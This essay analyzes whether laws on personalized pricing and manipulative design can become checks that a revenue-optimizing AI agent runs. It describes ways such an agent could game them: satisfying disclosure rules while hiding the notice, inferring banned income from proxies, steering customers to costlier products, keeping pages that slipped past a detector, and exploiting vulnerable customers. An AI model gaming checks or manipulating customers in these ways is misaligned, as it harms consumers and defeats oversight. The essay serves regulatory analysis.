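New York State's disclosure rule is already close to a check a machine can run. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Countdown to Data Privacy Day* (2026) explains that the notice has fixed wording and must appear next to every display, offer or advertisement of a personalized price. Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026) quotes the definition of personal data, which includes anything that someone could reasonably link "with a specific consumer or device". An agent can check whether it used such data and whether the required wording is on the screen.

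The FTC's draft would be harder to turn into a check a machine can run. It leaves open what counts as personal data for this purpose, as Alston & Bird notes, and it sets no standard wording. The agent would have to explain the basis for its own prices, and someone would have to judge whether the explanation is true.

Customers must also be able to see the notice. Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* reports that New York's attorney general wrote to Instacart in January 2026 suggesting that its disclosures might not be "clear and conspicuous". A machine can measure the size and position of the text, but these are only proxies for whether customers see it.

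Sellers that Connecticut's ban doesn't cover must give a more informative notice: "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." To use it correctly, the agent has to know the price before the increase. If the normal price in market B is $40, two customers need the notice. If it is $100, nobody does, because the law exempts discounts.

Even a correct notice may not help consumers much. ESRI's *Online disclosures fail to make consumers aware of personalised pricing* (2021) summarizes a laboratory experiment that the Irish research institute ran in Ireland and Chile. Participants did a task that revealed information about what they might be willing to pay, then shopped in a simulated online store where two retailers sold equivalent items. Some of the purchases were real. The full report, *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers*, found that notices did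 little to help people identify or understand personalized prices, and it could not confirm any significant effect on what they bought. Participants on average thought that personalized pricing was unfair and should be illegal, so indifference is unlikely to explain these results.

The wording of a mandatory notice may affect whether people buy. *Consumers Beware* (van Boom, van der Rest and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies in which certain phrasings changed people's intention to buy. But intentions are weaker evidence than purchases, and the wording can only affect shoppers who read the notice.

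A revenue-optimizing agent can therefore obey the disclosure rule by putting the notice on every screen and still collect the extra $120 in market B. If it can also choose the notice's design, it will favor the lawful version that loses the fewest sales, which is likely to be one that few people read.

### Banned data and its proxies

A ban on using certain data is easy to enforce when it names the fields, because an engineer can remove them. But the agent may be able to infer much the same information from the remaining data. Suppose a market has 20 high earners who would pay $100 and 80 other customers who would pay $40. The law bans the agent from using income, but it still has each customer's phone model and postcode, and may be able to use them to work out who the high earners are.

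| Phone and postcode | High earners | Others | Most profitable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phone, expensive postcode | 16 | 4 | $100 |
| New phone, other postcode | 2 | 16 | $40 |
| Old phone, expensive postcode | 2 | 16 | $40 |
| Old phone, other postcode | 0 | 44 | $40 |

Without data, the seller would charge everyone $40 and make $2,000. With income data, it would make $3,200. With phone and postcode data instead, it makes $2,880, so it keeps $880 of the $1,200 gain from income data, or 73%. If the law also bans postcodes, phone data alone still adds $680. When the agent uses both phones and postcodes, four people do worse than if it had used their income. They have new phones and live in expensive postcodes but would pay only $40, so they see a price of $100 and don't buy.

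Lawmakers can respond by banning all personal data from pricing, as the One Fair Price Act would. An engineer could then give the pricing software the transaction $z$ but nothing about the customer. This version is the easiest to check, but exemptions can allow some personal data again. Maryland allows price differences that reflect supply or demand in different locations. If that exemption covers a customer's home postcode, the agent keeps the $680, because in this example postcodes alone are worth as much as phones alone.

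Another response is to ban the proxies too. Maryland's law separately restricts the use of data that "alone or in combination, directly or by implication" identifies a legally protected characteristic, and New Jersey's covers data inferred from other data. But of the 20 people with a new phone and an expensive postcode, only 16, or 80%, are high earners. These definitions set no threshold for how accurate a proxy must be to count as identifying someone's income, or their ethnicity in a similar case.

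EU law mostly uses narrower bans. Equality directives forbid using characteristics such as race or gender in pricing decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*. Article 12 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban using especially sensitive data, such as health data, to target advertisements. Article 13, on prices, is instead based on harm and vulnerability, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

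A regulator can also ignore the inputs and look at the prices. Andrew Smith of the FTC wrote in 2020 that, when checking algorithms for illegal discrimination, the agency looks for proxies such as census tract, but "regardless of the inputs, we review the outcomes". *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) analyzes a strict version, in which each protected group must face the same distribution of prices. If the rule protected income groups in the example, the seller could offer a fifth of high earners the $100 price only if it also offered that price to a fifth of the others. It would lose more from missed sales than it gained from the higher price, so it would charge everyone $40.

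When valuations vary more, the results are mixed. In the paper's model, customers with mid-range valuations keep some surplus, those with the highest valuations keep none, and those with the lowest can't afford the product. The check also requires someone to hold the data that the agent isn't allowed to use, because nobody can compare the prices that high and low earners see without income records.

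### Changing the customer and nothing else

An agent can test for equal treatment by keeping the transaction fixed, replacing the customer's record with someone else's and recalculating the price. If the price changes, it depends on the customer's data. In market B, replacing the record of one of the two customers with that of one of the eight changes the price from $100 to $40, so the agent fails the test.

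This counterfactual price test resembles a standard from research on algorithmic discrimination. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) calls a prediction fair to a person if its probability distribution would have been the same had they belonged to a different protected group. Because this standard compares probabilities, an agent that sets prices at random, with the same odds for everyone, would pass. Amazon's DVD prices in 2000 would have passed too, if they were as random as the company said.

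Testing the effect of one characteristic is harder than replacing the whole customer, because changing one thing about a person can change others. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives the example of checking whether a loan applicant with a 60% chance of approval would have the same chance if the applicant were a woman. Changing only the gender on the form isn't enough, since gender can affect other entries on it.

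Under the income ban, changing only the income field would not affect prices, so the agent would pass the test while still charging 16 of the 20 high earners $100. A proper test would also change whatever follows from having a lower income. If those 16 people had the phones and postcodes typical of the other 80 customers, about 15 of them would pay $40 instead. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes counting such switches in each direction, and a regulator could set a limit on that count. But the count depends on a model of what causes what. Someone who thinks that people choose postcodes mainly to be near their families would count fewer switches.

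Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that this effort is largely unnecessary. They find that any algorithm that meets the counterfactual standard also gives every group the same distribution of outcomes, and that an algorithm with equal distributions needs only a trivial change to meet the standard. If they are right, a regulator could compare prices between groups and skip the causal model. But the standard in *Counterfactual Fairness* is meant to protect individuals, and a comparison of groups can't show that a particular customer would have paid the same price if they had belonged to another group.

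China's rule avoids the causal problem because it isn't limited to one characteristic, so the agent can replace everything about the customer at once. The difficulty is defining "equal conditions", which requires deciding what belongs to the customer and what belongs to the transaction.

#### When customers cost different amounts to serve

If delivery costs $15 to a remote village and $5 in the city, a $10 price difference seems fair, so the agent should subtract the cost of serving each customer before comparing prices. The test also has to compare prices offered at the same moment, so that it doesn't count dynamic pricing as personalization.

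The answer is less clear when the cost depends on the customer's habits. Someone who returns half the shoes they order might cost a shop $12 more per order. The shop would call this a cost of the transaction, while the customer could say that the agent is using their purchase history against them. Under China's regulation for dominant companies, differences in habits don't make trading conditions unequal, which favors the customer. In insurance and credit, the customer's risk is much of the cost, so the test would forbid the ordinary way of setting prices.

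American state laws leave the same decision to later judgment. Connecticut allows price differences based on "justifiable" differences in cost, and New Jersey allows them for "reasonable" costs. New Jersey also requires that the price change no more than once in 24 hours, which a machine can check. The company supplies the cost figures, so if its agent may charge for costs, the company has a reason to find more of them.

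### When an equal-price rule backfires

A rule can allow prices to differ up to a limit. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes two such limits. A difference limit caps the gap between the highest and lowest price, and a ratio limit caps the highest price as a multiple of the lowest. Both are easy to compute, but the right cap depends on the market.

With a $30 difference limit in market B, the agent would charge $70 and $40. Its profit would be $260, more than the $200 from a single price, and the two customers who would have paid $100 would each save $30. In market A, the agent would charge everyone $100, because that earns a profit of $400 and the $70 and $40 prices would earn $350. The five customers who can pay only $40 would then not buy. With a looser limit of $50, the agent would charge $90 and $40 in market A, so all ten customers would buy and five of them would save $10 each.

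Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, prove a more general version of this result. In their main model, a single seller faces two groups whose valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. It first works out its preferred price for each group, $p_0^*$ and $p_1^*$. The fairness rule then requires

$$|p_0-p_1|\le(1-\alpha)\,|p_0^*-p_1^*|$$

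where $\alpha=0$ means no restriction and $\alpha=1$ means equal prices. Tightening the rule from zero helps customers as a whole, up to a point where the seller gives up on the group with lower valuations. Beyond that point, both the seller and its customers as a whole are worse off than with no rule.

In their numerical example, with amounts scaled up for readability, a product costs $60 to supply. A first group, 35% of customers, values it at up to $100, and a second group, the rest, at up to $450. Without a rule, the seller charges the first group $80 and the second $255. If the rule closes about a fifth of the gap between these prices, they become roughly $91 and $229, and their formulas imply that total consumer surplus rises by about 26%, the best result under any setting of the rule. If the rule is slightly stricter, the seller earns more by charging everyone $255. Nobody in the first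 group can then buy, and total consumer surplus falls to about 2.5% below where it started, the worst result under any setting.

Equal prices are also only one idea of fairness. Cohen and colleagues consider three others: that the same share of each group buys, that the average person in each group gets the same surplus, and that the people who don't buy value the product equally in both groups. They prove that no prices can satisfy all four if the groups' average valuations differ. In their main model, requiring equal purchase rates or equal surplus always reduces the combined welfare of seller and customers. Requiring equal valuations among people who don't buy always increases it, although the seller may still abandon one group. Only the equal-price requirement can be checked from prices alone. The others need estimates of what customers would pay, including those who never bought anything.

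These results assume one seller that already knows how each group's valuations are spread, but a real agent has to learn this while it sells. *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (2021) studies a seller that must keep within the permitted price gap at every step while it is still learning demand. Under the formula, that gap depends on the prices the seller would choose without the rule, so a company could loosen its own limit by overestimating how far apart those prices would be. The paper also mentions a simpler version that caps the difference at a fixed, known amount. This is better because anyone can check it without the agent's estimates, though a regulator would have to set an amount for each market.

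The check also has to apply to the right part of the system. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) distinguishes fair demand estimates from fair prices. An agent can predict two groups' behavior equally well and still charge one $100 and the other $40, so fair estimates alone would not satisfy an equal-price rule.

### Harm compared with what?

The harm rule gets closest to what economists worry about, but the agent can't run it without $p_0$, the price it would have charged without personalization. Under New Jersey's law, customers will be able to sue for three times their loss, but FPF notes that it is unclear how a court would calculate the loss from a personalized price. In market B, the loss would be $60 for each of the two customers if the price without personalization is $40, and nothing if it is $100.

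A regulator could replace $p_0$ with something observable, such as the median price that customers paid for the product that week. In market B the median is $40, so the two $100 prices would fail, as they should. In market A, five customers pay $100 and five pay $40, so the median is $70. The $100 prices would fail there too, even though those five people would also have paid $100 without personalization. This change makes the condition decidable, but the condition no longer distinguishes the harmful market from the harmless one.

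### Steering when prices are fixed

An agent that must charge everyone the same price for each product can still choose which product each customer sees. Suppose the seller in market B offers a standard box for $40 and a deluxe box for $100, which holds the same contents in nicer packaging. The agent shows the deluxe box to the two customers who would pay $100 and puts the standard one on the last page. It shows the other eight the standard box. If those two customers don't look that far, everyone pays what they paid under personalized prices.

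Steering satisfies all four rules because each box has one price for everyone. The Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey laws define the practice they restrict by how a seller sets prices, so they probably don't cover steering either. A strict price rule may therefore push an optimizer toward steering.

The counterfactual test can be extended from the price to the whole screen. The agent swaps in a different customer and checks whether the same products appear in the same order. But this would also stop a grocer from showing vegetarian meals first to vegetarians. A narrower check would require that everyone who sorts by price sees the same list, and that the cheapest version of a product takes every customer the same number of clicks to reach. The agent can count clicks, but someone has to decide when two products are versions of the same thing, which is easy for the deluxe box but not for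 a phone with slightly more memory.

The table scores the four forms of price rule against the four needs of a specification.

| Form of rule | Defined inputs | Decidable condition | Threshold | Someone who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Yes in New York State; not yet in the FTC's draft | Yes for fixed wording; no for "clear and conspicuous" | Yes: one missing notice is a breach | Partly: anyone can see a notice, but not whether a price without one is personalized |
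| Do not use certain data | Yes for named fields or all personal data; no for proxies | Yes for named fields; no for proxies | Yes for named fields; none for proxies | Only with access to the agent's inputs |
| Same price under equal conditions | Partly: costs and risk are disputed | Yes, once someone defines equal conditions | Yes: zero or a fixed cap | Yes, by comparing offers, if cost figures are available |
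| Do not cause harm | No: the price without personalization is an estimate | Only with a substitute such as the median price | No | No, unless the checker can estimate that price independently |

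## Can manipulation be measured well enough to forbid it to an agent?

An agent that must charge everyone the same price can still influence what customers believe and how hard it is for them to say no. EU consumer law, the FTC's unfairness test and the EU's AI Act all limit this. But they don't define "material distortion", "substantial injury" or "purposefully manipulative" numerically, so an engineer has to find a measurable proxy for each.

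### Extra sales and reversed sales

Suppose a shop shows a random half of its visitors a plain page for a phone charger and shows the rest a page written by the agent. 10% of visitors buy from the plain page, and 14% buy from the agent's page. The obvious measure of manipulation is the difference, 4 percentage points.

A limit on extra sales fails because true information also raises sales. One agent might reach 14% by correctly telling visitors that the charger fits their phone, and another by falsely saying that it is almost sold out. The limit would treat the two alike. Material distortion also requires that the practice impair an informed decision, and sales figures don't show whether it did.

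A second measure covers that part. After each sale, the shop gives the buyer the relevant facts and offers a full refund in one click. The table shows hypothetical results.

| Per 1,000 visitors | Plain page | "Fits your phone" (true) | "Almost sold out" (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| Reverse the purchase once informed | 5 | 6 | 40 |

Some people change their minds whatever page they saw, so the measure should be the excess over the plain page:

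$$M = R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{plain}}$$

Here $R$ is the share of visitors who buy and then reverse the purchase once informed. $M$ is 0.1 percentage points for the true message and 3.5 for the false one.

The two measures can differ widely. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, persuasion changed many people's choice of book, but telling them which books were sponsored had little effect on how many kept their choice. Perhaps most readers were happy with their book, or a free book wasn't worth reconsidering. People also grow attached to things they already own, so counting reversals probably understates manipulation.

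Both measures describe groups, and detecting small effects requires large groups. Reliably detecting a difference between 10% and 14% takes about 1,000 visitors per page. If the agent manipulates only one customer in fifty, a test that can't identify those customers in advance needs about 50,000 visitors per page to include 1,000 of them.

### Who decides what is neutral and informed?

The result can depend on which plain page is used as the baseline. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) describes three possible baselines: a standard taken from regulation or users' reasonable expectations, the same page without the suspect element, or a competitor's page. A company that wants a low score will prefer the competitor with the worst page. If every rival also shows a false low-stock notice and sells to 14% of visitors, the measured effect is zero.

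They also suggest comparing a design with many slight variations of it and treating an outlier as suspect. This comparison doesn't require a neutral page, and an agent that has tested hundreds of versions already has the data. But a design might be an outlier simply because it is the clearest version.

The term "informed" is just as open to interpretation. Many buyers will reverse an honest sale if they are told about a rival's lower price, but hardly any will reverse a sale based on a false claim of low stock if they aren't told the real stock level. A regulator would have to write the list of facts, and preferably the message too, because an agent would choose the wording that loses the fewest sales.

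Then there is the threshold. Luguri and Strahilevitz proposed that a design counts as a dark pattern if it more than doubles the rate at which people accept an offer. If $q$ is the rate under the design and $p$ the rate without it, the share of acceptances due to the design is

$$\frac{q-p}{q}$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $q$ is more than twice $p$. Any given acceptance is then more likely than not due to the design, which resembles the standard of proof in civil cases. At 14% against 10% the share is only 29%, so the false notice passes. And if 60% of people would accept anyway, no design can fail.

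### Unfairness as a sum

The FTC's test is easier to write as arithmetic, because it already compares costs with benefits. A practice is unfair if

$$\sum_i \ell_i\,a_i > B$$

and the total on the left is substantial. Here $\ell_i$ is customer $i$'s loss, $a_i$ is 1 if the customer could not reasonably have avoided it and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is the benefit to consumers or competition.

In the earlier example, six cancellation screens led 200 of 1,000 departing customers to pay another €10. If the company offers those 200 a refund and a one-click exit, and 150 accept, the loss is €1,500. To estimate how many could have avoided it, a tester could pay ordinary people to cancel a trial account. If 15% try and fail, the company can hardly argue that customers only had to keep clicking. The benefit includes whatever the 50 who are glad they stayed gained from the six screens, beyond what a single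 screen with the same offer would have given them.

The other 800 customers got out, but if each lost three minutes, together they lost 40 hours. Mathur and colleagues count wasted time and attention as a loss of welfare, but note that the FTC had in recent years focused on significant injuries such as financial losses. Someone must decide whether to count lost time and how many euros make an injury substantial.

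### What would make manipulation "purposeful"?

The AI Act's phrase concerns the system as well as the customer. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the system's reward in training. Engineers can look for an incentive to influence customers by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether any path from the agent's actions to its reward runs through the customer's mind. The false notice makes the customer believe that stock is low, which leads to a purchase and brings in revenue. But the true message about the charger also brings in revenue by changing what the customer believes. Almost any sales agent has an incentive to influence customers, so testing for that incentive can't distinguish an honest agent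 from a dishonest one.

Intent, in their sense, means that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. This excludes accidents, such as an agent trying a misleading page once at random. They suggest that a test could build on work that checks whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects. For example, an engineer could run the agent on simulated customers who ignore stock notices. If the agent stops showing the notices, it was showing them for their effect on people. This establishes a purpose but doesn't show that the notices were manipulative, because an agent would also stop showing true notices that everyone ignored.

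*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in conversation, gets closer to measuring dishonest intent by comparing a model's private reasoning with its reply. One of its rules applies when the model recognizes in its reasoning that the user is wrong but tells the user they are right. The comparison works only if the agent writes out its reasoning and that reasoning reflects what drives its behavior, so it can't be used on software that picks pages from a table of past sales, which has no reasoning to read.

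Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The simplest test is to ask them whether they are aware of it, but people often misunderstand how a system works, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Covertness also misses the six cancellation screens, because customers can see them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) interprets the Act's phrase in terms of incentive, intent and covertness. It accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

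To measure harm, we again have to ask what would have happened otherwise. Checking whether each sentence is true isn't enough to detect manipulation, because true statements can mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about recent crashes.

The Act's requirement of significant harm is also hard to test in experiments. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, point out that researchers can't ethically inflict real harm on participants. A controlled test can therefore show that an agent changes people's decisions, but someone has to extrapolate from that result to significant harm.

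### Penalizing changes in what people want

An agent that deals with the same customers for months may find it more profitable to change their tastes than to serve them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a training objective that discourages this. It judges every recommendation by three sets of preferences: the ones the user has now, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The random recommendations approximate having no recommender at all. In simplified notation, the system maximizes

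$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat r_t(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\Big]$$

where $\hat r_t(u)$ is the value of the item chosen at step $t$ to someone with preferences $u$. The current, original and random-recommendation preferences are $u_t$, $u_0$ and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, and the weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two count. The table gives the results for simulated users when all three counted equally.

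| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Trained on engagement only | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The engagement-only system had led people to content they would originally have found worthless. Avoiding this reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers had designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would increase engagement, so the result shows that the penalty can work but not how often real systems need it.

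If applied to the subscription agent, the method would give a low score to a premium plan that a customer wants only after weeks of prompting, but it would also penalize helping someone discover a kind of music they come to love. Carroll and colleagues list only the changes they trust and treat the rest with caution, so they accept that their method will flag some harmless changes.

Dark patterns pose a harder problem for the method, which infers preferences from choices using a model of how people choose. Its predictions held up when the researchers made that model somewhat wrong, but a customer who says yes to a confusing question reveals almost nothing about what they want. The method is therefore better suited to slow changes in taste than to deceptive checkout designs.

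A simpler idea is to ask people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. A subscription seller could ask new customers how long they expect to stay and compare their answers with how long they do stay. The company has an interest in not asking, so the law would probably have to require it.

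### Which values should the measure protect?

These technical choices reflect a disagreement about what is wrong with manipulation. Mathur and colleagues examined 19 definitions of dark patterns and found no single concern common to them all. Some definitions require deception, although nagging and obstruction can be entirely truthful. The researchers propose four ways of judging a design, each with its own measurements. The table applies them to a confusing question about signing up for marketing.

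| Value | What a researcher could measure |
|---|---|
| Individual welfare | How much further people's choices are from their preferences than with a clear question |
| Collective welfare | Whether people trust the market less afterward |
| Regulatory objectives | How many people understand what each option does |
| Individual autonomy | How many people notice that they have a choice |

The FTC's unfairness test mainly protects welfare. According to *Regulating Dark Patterns* (Brenncke, 2023), EU rules on dark patterns protect autonomy. A design that leaves nearly everyone better off while bypassing their judgment could therefore pass in the United States and fail in the EU. Autonomy is also the broader value. *Regulating Dark Patterns* lists six kinds of violation, including presenting options in a non-neutral way, which few shop pages avoid. Mathur and colleagues consider regulatory objectives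 the easiest to turn into metrics, because the value is already set by law.

### What a blacklist can check

A blacklist avoids much of this by naming designs. An agent can compare a countdown clock with the time the offer really ends, check for unequal buttons by comparing their size, contrast and position, and check for extra steps by counting the screens needed to cancel and to sign up. None of these checks requires a neutral page or an estimate of what anyone would have bought. The countdown rule alone would matter, since an earlier survey of shopping sites found that over 40% of the timers either restarted when they ran out or made no difference to the offer.

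The agent is well placed to run such checks because it has the shop's records. Rossi and Parkin (2026), in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, interviewed nine people who work in or alongside European regulators. The interviewees explained that nobody can verify a low-stock notice from the screen alone, so regulators have to ask the company or inspect its premises.

An agent that invents its own pages also needs software that recognizes a listed pattern in a new form. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) had a GPT-5 agent go through the process for requesting one's personal data at 100 data brokers, companies that trade in such data, and compared its findings with human labels. The agent completed 87% of the processes, and 87% of its labels in those were right. Overall, it found 74% of the patterns.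 Results for five of the eight patterns show where it struggled.

| Pattern | Share found | Share of its reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting visual elements | 100% | 84% |
| Added steps | 91% | 95% |
| Instructions that conflict | 71% | 96% |
| Information scattered over many pages | 73% | 62% |
| Hidden information | 41% | 85% |

The agent did well when the evidence was on one screen, but badly when it had to notice that something was missing. Worked examples in its instructions helped a lot. With neither these examples nor a description of its role as auditor, it found only 60% of the dark patterns. In *DECEPTICON* (late 2025), the detectors correctly identified a dark pattern at some point in at least 63% of the tasks that contained one, but their accuracy at each step ranged from 32% to 71%.

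These scores probably overstate how well a detector would restrain an optimizer. Suppose an agent tries 100 pages with dark patterns and a detector catches 74. The agent discards those and keeps whichever of the other 26 earns the most, so its customers see only a page that the detector missed. People already try to evade detection in similar ways. Rossi and Parkin report that some businesses block visits from government addresses or write code that is hard for software to parse.

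#### How far do human experts agree?

A detector can't be much better than the labels used to judge it. Researchers measure agreement between labelers with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the labelers agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), two coders judged whether each of 150 chatbot replies contained a dark pattern, and they agreed on 90.7% of them. Chance alone would have produced about 58% agreement, so kappa was 0.78. The next table adds three other studies, including *Don't Click That* (2026), which inserted known patterns into harmless web pages, and *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), in which three raters judged a chatbot's replies in creative writing sessions.

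| Material judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Web pages with inserted patterns, by type (*Don't Click That*) | 0.89 |
| Chatbot replies, some scripted to contain patterns (*AI Watchdog*) | 0.78 |
| Real websites, after the labelers discussed disagreements (Sun and colleagues) | 0.74 |
| Real websites, before that discussion (Sun and colleagues) | 0.52 |
| Unscripted chatbot replies (*Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*) | 0.39 |

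The studies used different patterns and versions of kappa, so small differences between their scores mean little. But agreement was highest where researchers planted the pattern and lowest where a chatbot wrote freely. In the last study, it ranged from 0.63 for policing the user's tone to 0.11 for sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). The sycophancy figure overstates the disagreement because raters saw sycophancy almost everywhere, so kappa discounts much of their agreement as chance.

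The officials whom Rossi and Parkin interviewed use software to find suspicious sites, but none thought it could establish a violation by itself. A fine has to hold up in court, but a filter inside an agent can be less accurate, because a false alarm only stops the shop from using a page it could have used. In the test by Sun and colleagues, about one report in eight was wrong. A detector with that error rate may be too unreliable to justify a fine but could still be useful inside an agent.

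### Text written for each customer

Lists of interface designs offer little help with an agent that writes a new message for every customer. Researchers have therefore listed conversational tactics. *CogManip* provides written rules for 15 tactics, including emotional blackmail, which covers implying that a user's refusal will hurt their family. Language models can judge large numbers of replies against such rules. *DarkBench* used them as judges in 27,720 evaluations of replies from 14 models.

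There is also evidence that counting manipulative tactics doesn't measure influence. In nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Two-thirds of them talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and the rest read cards that also favored one side. One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics. Another was given only the goal and told not to deceive. A language model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, because policy was the only subject on which the researchers had compared its judgments with human ones. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions about policy.

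A filter that removed most of the listed tactics might therefore leave the agent just as influential. That could be harmless if the remaining influence comes from good arguments, but the experiment measured changes of mind without separating persuasion from manipulation. The link also varied by subject. Instructions to manipulate did increase some effects when the subject was investments or supplements. Results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a limit set in one market may not suit another.

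A list of tactics can also miss the bias of the bookshop chatbots, which praised only the sponsored books. Each sentence could be true and free of pressure, because the bias was in how the descriptions differed. To detect this bias, a checker would have to compare everything the agent wrote about all the books.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a shop's agent truthfully tells buyers that only three chargers are left, and the purchase rate rises from 10% to 14%. A ban on false scarcity claims permits the notice, and few buyers reverse the purchase when they learn that it was true. But if 500 more chargers are due tomorrow, the notice is still true, so the ban may miss it, while buyers who learn about the delivery may well ask for a refund. An agent that controls how much stock to release could make almost any scarcity notice true. Counting reversals works better than the ban in this case, provided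 that buyers are told about the delivery.

In the second case, 1,000 customers start to cancel a €10 plan because money is tight. Two agents reply with equal sympathy, but one offers a free two-month pause and the other mentions that the family's shared playlists will disappear. Each persuades 200 people to stay. Neither lies or adds a screen, so a blacklist of interface designs permits both. Whether a rule against emotional blackmail applies would depend on how a judge reads the remark about the playlists.

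A week later, the shop sends a one-click exit message to everyone who stayed. In the group offered a pause, 20 leave. In the playlist group, 110 leave, 50 confirm that they want to stay and 40 don't answer. Some of the 40 may not have noticed the exit message, so their silence doesn't prove that they wanted to stay. Depending on how they are counted, the playlist message kept between 110 and 150 people who didn't want to stay. That range is wide, but it is well above the other agent's result unless most of the pause group ignored the exit message.

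The last case is a default that suits most people. Of 1,000 customers buying antivirus software, 800 want it to renew automatically. If the renewal box starts empty, 500 tick it and 300 people who want renewal go without. If the box starts ticked, 950 leave it that way, including 150 who don't want renewal. The ticked box therefore leaves 15% of customers with the wrong result, while the empty box leaves 30%. Yet the ticked box looks bad on both measures, because it raises acceptance by 45 percentage points and produces 150 purchases that people would reverse.

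The reversal measure misses this because it counts unwanted purchases but not unwanted refusals. Counting both would fix that, but the two mistakes are not equally harmful. An unwanted renewal takes someone's money, while a reminder can prompt someone to renew before their protection lapses. A ban on pre-ticked boxes leaves more people with a choice they didn't want, but it may be the better rule for a revenue-optimizing agent, which would look for the defaults that earn the most, whether or not they suit most people. The shop could also leave both options blank and require a choice.

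### Does vagueness protect customers?

If measures and lists have such gaps, it may seem better to leave the standard vague, so that companies have to avoid borderline conduct instead of doing everything a precise rule would allow.

Suppose the agent's page has 1,000 visitors, each sale earns €10, and the penalty for a breach is €5,000. If a published rule limits the share of visitors who buy to 20%, the agent will aim for 19.9%. Now suppose the company knows only that a court will set the limit somewhere between 12% and 20%, with every point equally likely. Above 12%, each extra percentage point earns €100 but adds €625 in expected penalties, so the agent stops at 12%. The vague rule protects customers better than a clear limit of 16%, the middle of the range, but only because the penalty is high. If the penalty were below €800, each extra point would earn more than it added in expected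 penalties, and the agent would go above 20%.

The example also shows why a vague standard can't replace measurement. The agent stopped at 12% because someone had given it the range, the probabilities and the penalty. An agent trained only on revenue won't respond to the phrase "materially distorts", or to the risk of a lawsuit that nobody has included in its reward. Someone first has to convert the vague standard into numbers or examples.

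Carroll and colleagues note that any proxy for what users want is subject to Goodhart's law, which means it can become less reliable once an agent is trained to optimize it. An agent trained to keep reversed purchases low could learn to target people who never open the follow-up message. Those customers would reverse few purchases, so by this measure the company would appear to treat them best.

The exact measure can instead apply to the agent and the vague standard to the company. The agent gets the blacklist as fixed limits, plus a cap on reversed purchases, with silence counted as a reversal. The company remains liable under the general clause if the agent finds a way around these limits, so it has a reason to set the cap well below the level a court might tolerate. Research can also help connect the standard to the measure. Ahuja, Gunawan and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Patterns and the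 EU Digital Services Act*, match 59 known dark patterns to the three kinds of interference that the act forbids, and identify eight design factors that help determine when a pattern amounts to such interference. Engineers could start from those factors when assessing a design that isn't on any list.

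## When does an agent "know" that a customer is vulnerable?

Several EU rules give extra protection to vulnerable people, but some apply only if the trader knows or could foresee that a customer is vulnerable. A revenue-optimizing agent can charge vulnerable people more without anyone at the company knowing which customers are vulnerable.

Suppose a phone company's agent offers the same monthly plan at €20 or €26. People in serious debt often can't switch, because rival companies check their credit records. The agent has no data field called "debt". But it has learned that customers who open the "pay later" page, or write "can you take it after Friday?", rarely leave when the price goes up, so it charges them €26. Of its 10,000 customers, 1,000 are in serious debt. The agent charges €26 to 800 of them and to 900 of the other 9,000.

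### Three thresholds

| | Proposed pricing rule (Digital Fairness Act, Article 13) | Existing directive (Article 5(3)) | AI Act (Article 5(1)(b)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the trader must know | That the customer is a minor or vulnerable, "with reasonable certainty" | Nothing, if it could reasonably have foreseen the effect on vulnerable people | Nothing, if the system has the prohibited effect |
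| What else a regulator must show | The price is reasonably likely to cause harm | The practice is likely to distort a decision | Material distortion, and actual or likely significant harm |

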